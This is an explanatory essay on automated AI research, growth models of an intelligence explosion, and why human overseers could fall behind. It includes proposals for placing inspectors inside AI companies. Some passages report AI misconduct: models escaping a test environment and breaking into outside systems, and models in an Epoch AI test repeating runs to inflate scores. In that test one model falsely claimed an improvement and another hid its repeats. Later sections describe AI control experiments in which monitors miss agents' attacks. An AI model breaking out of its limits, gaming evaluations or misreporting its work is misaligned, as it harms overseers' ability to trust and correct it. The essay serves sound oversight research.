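# Why an intelligence explosion could escape human oversight, and how inspectors could restrict automated AI research

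## What automated AI research is, and why people propose inspecting it

Automated AI research is research and engineering on AI systems that other AI systems carry out, with little or no human work on each task. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already do a good deal of it. Much of the work is routine, such as writing code, restarting crashed experiments and finding out why one version of a program is slower than another. Automated AI research attracts attention because it produces better AI systems, which can then do more of the research. Some researchers think this loop could compress years of progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion, and that people might lose the ability to supervise the systems it produces. Some people therefore propose putting inspectors inside the companies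 before an intelligence explosion starts.

### How a frontier model is made

A model begins with an idea for an improvement, such as cleaner training data or a change to the learning algorithm. Researchers try the idea on a small model first, because compute (computing power, usually counted in chips or chip-hours) is expensive and many ideas fail. Each trial runs as a job on the company's cluster of chips. Ideas that work go into a large training run, the computation that produces the model itself. Such a run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. Staff then test it for ability and for dangerous behaviour. The company usually uses the model internally, which is called internal deployment, before releasing it to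 the public.

AI systems now contribute to nearly all of this work, mostly as agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Automation has advanced furthest in coding and repair. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own practice, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days.

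Agents also do well at small experiments with a fixed goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The improvement between models is more informative than the 52-times figure, which depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't measure a speed-up of real training.

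In a harder trial, also from April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

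AI models remain weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic tested this using 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed its models the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judge whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing only detours favoured the models, so these win rates don't show superhuman judgement. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

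OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's agents into six phases of research work (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating). Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. People at OpenAI set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

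### What the companies report, and what their figures leave out

Two figures from Anthropic have become the standard evidence that the shift is real. The share of its approved code that AI systems wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and engineering work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to measurements Anthropic published in September. Chan and colleagues report both figures. The second seems to me the stronger evidence because it measures whole pieces of work instead of lines of text.

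On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, explains that this system would set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than humans worked. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

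None of these numbers measures research progress. Lines of code measure only how much code is written. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent AI evaluator METR, starts from the same eightfold rise and points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa's models still imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if a line of code today is as good and as terse as one from before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

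An agent-workday, similarly, measures only how many hours an agent ran, not whether it made progress or how often a person had to intervene. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's supply of compute had also grown greatly since 2025. Staff estimates are no more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, but Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

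The closest thing to an outside check came on 5 November 2026, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, compute and staffing records and had interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

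This is much better evidence than the amount of code written, because it concerns the pace of improvement rather than the activity that goes into it. But outsiders can check only part of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

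The finding bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Roughly, the company meets the threshold if its pace of progress is double the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much, and the doubling is plausibly due to automation. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the METR findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

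### Assistance, full automation and explosion

Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines overtaking people in a 1951 talk, and the mathematician I. J. Good set out the usual version of the argument in 1966. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

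For decades the argument was largely hypothetical, since no machine did much AI research. The current version is narrower and more concrete. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

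AI that assists research won't necessarily lead to AI that does all of it, and fully automated research won't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. People who discuss the subject often assume both steps.

AI might assist researchers without ever fully replacing them if more data and compute don't give it the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Anthropic lists this as a possible future but thinks a stall is unlikely. It argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is the sort of work agents now do well. That is a fair description of routine research, but it does not show that the human share of the work will shrink to nothing. The slower parts of a process also limit how much is gained by speeding up the others, a principle computer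 scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already found that once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the bottleneck.

AI research could be fully automated without causing an intelligence explosion. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need chips however clever the experimenter is, and long training runs slow progress. Researchers use growth models to estimate whether a growing automated workforce would overcome these constraints, but the models rest on little data. Chan and colleagues think the evidence leans towards yes, though they call it preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion.

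Others are less worried. According to Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote after Anthropic's June account that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Some sceptics think the warnings are business strategy. That suspicion is reasonable when a company both supplies the figures and gains from looking formidable, and it is another reason to have someone outside the company inspect the records.

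### The letter, and the case for inspectors

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

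A tally from that evening, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces, put the signatures at 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind unit. That was about 4% of the three workforces together, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's. It was a minority, then, but one with a great many senior people in it. The count later passed 1,350, by the reckoning in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

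The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, thought the wording was far too soft for the danger, in comments quoted by thezvi.

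Any such tool has to cover work that outsiders can't see. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting rules either don't cover internal research uses or don't specify what companies must report. Among other remedies, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside certain companies.

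The letter's signatories had written that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development. Eight days later, on 5 August, AI Frontiers published a more drastic answer, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary that credits its premise to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. It argues that human inspectors with broad access to the companies would be enough, and that nothing needs to be invented first. The commentary supports restricting automated research because AI systems work much faster than people, and a loop in which they design their successors might quickly produce systems more capable than their human monitors. At that point, it argues, people would probably be unable to oversee the systems or to intervene if they misbehaved.

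To prevent this, inspectors would check whether the jobs that use the most compute serve capabilities research, which is work meant to make AI systems more able, or cheaper to train and run. They would also limit how long agents may work alone, monitor how much compute the company uses to run finished models for its own purposes (internal inference), and keep AI systems from taking high-stakes actions such as starting a training run or authorising a deployment. AI Frontiers covers both the argument and these tools in one paragraph. It does not specify how large a job must be before an inspector checks it, how many hours an agent may run, or who decides what counts as capabilities research when the company and the inspector disagree.

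## How fast the feedback loop could run

Automating AI research accelerates progress only if the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Economists have modelled these two effects in other industries since the 1990s, and most forecasts of an intelligence explosion use their equations.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues start from the moment when AI systems can do all of the research. They describe what follows with one equation:

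dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding labour increases that speed. Doubling the labour doubles the speed if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, a constant amount of labour produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

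In an ordinary industry, E grows only when companies hire. Once AI systems do the research, E depends on A, because software that needs half the compute lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues therefore replace E with kA, where k is a constant. They make the same replacement for improvements that produce more capable systems instead of cheaper ones, though they call this potentially questionable, since it is unclear how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth. The growth rate of software quality then becomes

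(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1.

A is the weak point because researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of AI software. Most models treat it as efficiency. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that this describes a "labour explosion", in which a company runs more and more copies of a researcher whose ability stays the same. Ord still finds the efficiency version useful as something like a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

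### A worked example

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These are averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues add up nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

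Changing r changes the outcome a great deal. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and varies λ.

| r | Length of each doubling | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% of the one before | 17 months |
| 1.00 | Always 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 0.73 | 121% of the one before | About 98 months |

Even in the bottom row, the software becomes about 500 times better in eight years, but by the end it is improving at less than a fifth of its original rate.

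The example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden gain when a huge automated workforce first takes over. But its λ of 1.40 looks high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by about 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating some of each other's work. The usual version of the model, including Ord's, caps λ at 1. Lowering λ to 1 and keeping r the same would stretch the 17 months to about 23, because r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β.

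Taken literally, the equation also implies that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, which Chan and colleagues don't believe. Researchers must solve some problems in sequence, hardware speed is limited, and r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce by dividing a company's daily output of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) by the number of tokens in a day of research. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. These figures imply 20 million automated researchers, whereas frontier companies currently employ thousands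 of people. If the estimate of tokens per researcher-day is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the workforce could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If they need ten times as much, the range falls to between 200,000 and 20 million, still far more researchers than any company employs. The estimate also counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, including the part that now serves customers.

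Chan and colleagues calculate that the AI workforce would then grow 100-fold within months or years if software efficiency kept improving at its current pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The AI workforce is counted in equivalent workers, though, and 20 million of them would not necessarily produce thousands of times as many useful ideas.

### Diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation

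AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could still overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill's estimates also suggest this, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in the three subfields. But the 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

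Even those intervals may be too narrow, because they are calculated as if the method were correct. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which can miss work in neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some improvements help mainly in large models, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also omit things that would raise r, such as post-training and better software for using tools.

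*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate that drops the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a set of tasks that are all necessary, some of which AI cannot yet do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

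In this model, an explosion requires fast progress in both efficiency and capability, and the returns to each must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, companies get abundant AI labour for some tasks but still have to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, they have to spread the same compute thinly across more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. These results suggest that tasks which resist automation are a smaller obstacle than many people expect, since AI is learning to do them quickly. But the capability estimate comes from a benchmark of software and research tasks, and depends on an assumption about how many very long tasks real research contains. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard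 to automate.

The 49% is also not an overall probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs automated researchers. A shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop an explosion in some of the simulations where one occurs.

The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from 1.5 times a year, for the initial training of small models, to 10 times a year, for all software improvements together. Chan and colleagues' first doubling of 4.5 months corresponds to about 6 times a year. At 3 times a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use in their own calculation, Chan and colleagues'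 tenfold speed-up would take about 29 months instead of 17.

### Compute for experiments, and data

An automated researcher still needs chips to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. If labour replaces compute easily, a company with a fixed stock of chips can still speed up its research by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If it doesn't, millions of extra researchers will mostly wait for their experiments to run.

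Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, one input can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole process, and a software-driven explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They estimated the elasticity from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people to chips between 2014 and 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to wages.

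The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute depends on how compute is measured. It is 2.58 for raw compute, which means labour replaces chips easily. The estimate falls to −0.10 when compute is measured in experiments close to the size of the largest current models. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because frontier models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper.

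With only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, the data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio has changed much, the near-frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two estimates may define research differently, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about how AI companies divide their compute.

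The speed of the feedback loop depends partly on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They add that more efficient algorithms don't solve the problem on their own, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but make frontier models larger in the same proportion.

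All of these models hold the number of chips fixed, but in reality better AI brings in revenue and investment, and companies spend much of that money on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in an extended version of their model, where it can make acceleration easier to sustain. It is slower than feedback through software because companies have to manufacture and install the chips.

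Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Companies have partly avoided this shortage in mathematics and coding by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research suits this method because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. The method is less suited to biology, where experiments on living things are slow and expensive.

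This difference could make an explosion uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI gets much better at improving AI, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while its usefulness in the rest of the economy rises more slowly. They also expect spurts that end when AI exhausts one type of improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast.

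### Training runs and parallel work

Adding researchers doesn't shorten a computation whose steps must happen in order. Ord shows why delays such as months-long training runs matter. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years.

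That result depends on the generation time shrinking towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, for example, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite by a particular date, however large the gain in each round. It can still grow faster than exponentially, because each round can multiply capability by more than the last. A minimum generation time would therefore rule out a mathematical singularity, but not the kind of intelligence explosion that concerns policymakers.

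In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, each generation would have to deliver more than six doublings at once to match that pace. Companies could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, or by finding ways to train new models faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and they found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion.

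Dividing the work among a huge number of researchers may be just as hard. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. In standard growth models, by contrast, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short.

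Trammell adds the ceiling and lets it rise as technology improves. For instance, software that coordinates teams of agents allows more of them to work usefully on the same project. If the ceiling rises as fast as the research workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, automation may produce a faster but steady rate of progress.

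AI systems may coordinate better than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell regards their lack of diversity as a severe limitation today. Researchers could test how many agents can usefully work on a problem by giving larger and larger groups the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

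### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The models so far mostly concern a future in which automation is complete or nearly so. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation already produces a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any additional people or chips. They multiply the strengths of three links:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows
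- how much AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency grows
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the link from research to efficiency, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about seven points. To complete the loop, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which requires research productivity to rise by about 15% per point.

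They roughly estimate that each point has actually increased research effort by 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points do not quite double research effort, and the product of the three links is about 0.6. The loop is speeding up research, but on this estimate progress would slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips.

The 9% figure is based on engineers' reported productivity gains, which are unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has been rising. They also found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research, one of the main inputs to the calculation. That spending has changed quickly at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very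 loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Tests of current systems

If AI were already accelerating AI research, independent benchmarks might show faster progress. The most widely used candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives rough time horizons for leading models of 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026.

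Whether this is a speed-up depends on how one reads the trend. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Tadepalli puts the doubling time at four to seven months. Import AI's figures rose about 8-fold, 10-fold and 9-fold in the three successive years to 2025, which is extremely fast but nearly steady. Even a faster trend wouldn't show that AI caused the speed-up, because the companies were also adding staff and chips. METR's review of Anthropic's internal records is better evidence about the cause.

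Other evaluations directly test whether AI can do research. Agents do well on many automatically scored tasks, but much worse when they have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

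The agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed ideas close to those of the human authors, but they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

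The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had themselves already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues had good reasons not to rely on anonymous peer review. Developers can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try.

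Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, ran a test with a numerical target. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this technique. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a GPU (the type of chip used for AI) and no internet access.

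GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, or 35% if the amount it slowed training is ignored. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, although the model claimed that it had. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short, so the difficulty lies in carrying out an idea as well as having one. In a separate November test by Synthetic Sciences, covered in Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges.

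These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI systems could already run the whole research process alone, but weaker evidence about the next few years. Epoch AI tested a single invention, companies released better models before it finished its write-up, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. An intelligence explosion might also begin with the measurable tasks that agents already do well, as in the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

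Epoch AI's test also exposed a problem with relying on automated researchers' own reports. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, which made useless methods look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which reduces the time saved by automating it.

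## Why human overseers could fall behind

The case for restricting automated research rests on a claim about supervision as well as a forecast about speed. AI Frontiers makes that claim in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems do research much faster than people can check it (a speed gap).
2. Automated research may produce systems that are more capable than the people monitoring them (an ability gap).
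3. To oversee such systems, people must review the work in time to act on it, and must understand it well enough to recognise a fault.
4. People could therefore neither supervise the research nor intervene when it went wrong.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "oversight" to cover auditing models before deployment, monitoring them while they work, and investigating incidents afterwards. A speed gap or an ability gap could undermine all of these activities, but the remedies differ. A company can narrow a speed gap by hiring more reviewers, checking only a sample of the work or making agents wait. None of this helps if the reviewers can't follow the work. Ten people who don't read Japanese are no better than one at finding a mistake in a Japanese contract. Closing an ability gap requires better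 ways to test and understand models, or a limit on models' capabilities until those methods exist.

### How much people could check

Suppose a company's 2,000 research staff do nothing but check the work of AI systems, and each checks ten researcher-days of work per day, or one every 48 minutes. Together they would check 20,000 researcher-days of work a day. Two million automated researchers, the low end of the main workforce estimate by Chan and colleagues, would produce 2 million researcher-days of work a day, so the staff would check 1% of it.

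The staff numbers and reviewing speed are assumptions. The speed may be too high, because reviewers sometimes have to repeat part of a day's research to judge it. In the table, both assumptions stay fixed while the size of the automated workforce varies.

| Automated researchers | Share of work checked | Time per researcher-day if staff tried to check everything |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10% | About 5 minutes |
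| 2 million | 1% | 29 seconds |
| 20 million | 0.1% | 3 seconds |

Companies are nowhere near these numbers yet. OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August. If an agent-workday contains about as much to check as a researcher-day, and each person can check ten a day, its staff could check all of that work in about a third of their time. But the amount to check would rise quickly once the automated workforce began to grow. After a 100-fold expansion, the company would need 200,000 reviewers to keep checking 1% of the work.

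### How long errors stay hidden

Reviewers also have to find an error before too much other work depends on it. With 2 million automated researchers, every day of delay adds 2 million researcher-days of work that might build on the mistake.

Even at today's pace of AI research, overseers can take months to discover an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a task) for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic found three break-ins, but its search missed a set of transcripts that staff identified in August while assembling records for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*,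 2026).

That delay was about seven months. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is now, nearly six years of progress at today's pace would happen in that time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, describes a longer delay that the company disclosed in its own report. For eleven months, Anthropic did not notice a gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) related to chemical and biological risks.

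Finding out why a model misbehaved takes even longer. METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused a model's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. At that pace, the company could easily replace a model before investigators finished their report on it.

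Incidents can be discovered late for reasons other than human speed. The January break-in stayed hidden because nobody had searched the right records, and better record-keeping could prevent that. But the number of records is also a problem. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed, finding no further cases as serious as the four. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 77 working years to review the flagged transcripts.

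### When the overseer is weaker

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how oversight works when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. They had language models of different strengths play against each other in games that resemble oversight. In one, the overseer tries to spot a flaw the other model has hidden in a program. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger than the overseer. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage scores about ten points out of eleven.

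The estimated success rate was about 52% in a debate game, 14% in a social deduction game, 10% in the hidden-flaw game, and 9% in a war game. In all four, success fell further as the ability gap grew. These games are much simpler than reviewing a research project, and the overseers were models rather than people with weeks to think. But the results suggest that the difficulty depends heavily on the task, so a single number for the ability gap would be misleading.

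A more recent experiment is closer to conditions in an AI company. In *Multi-Agent AI Control*, Makins, Angelini and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of an AI company's code, with nine services and 86 ordinary tasks, and had agents pursue harmful goals there while another model monitored them. A weak monitor missed most of the attacks. A stronger one cut the rate at which attacks succeeded undetected by more than a factor of ten, but still missed some.

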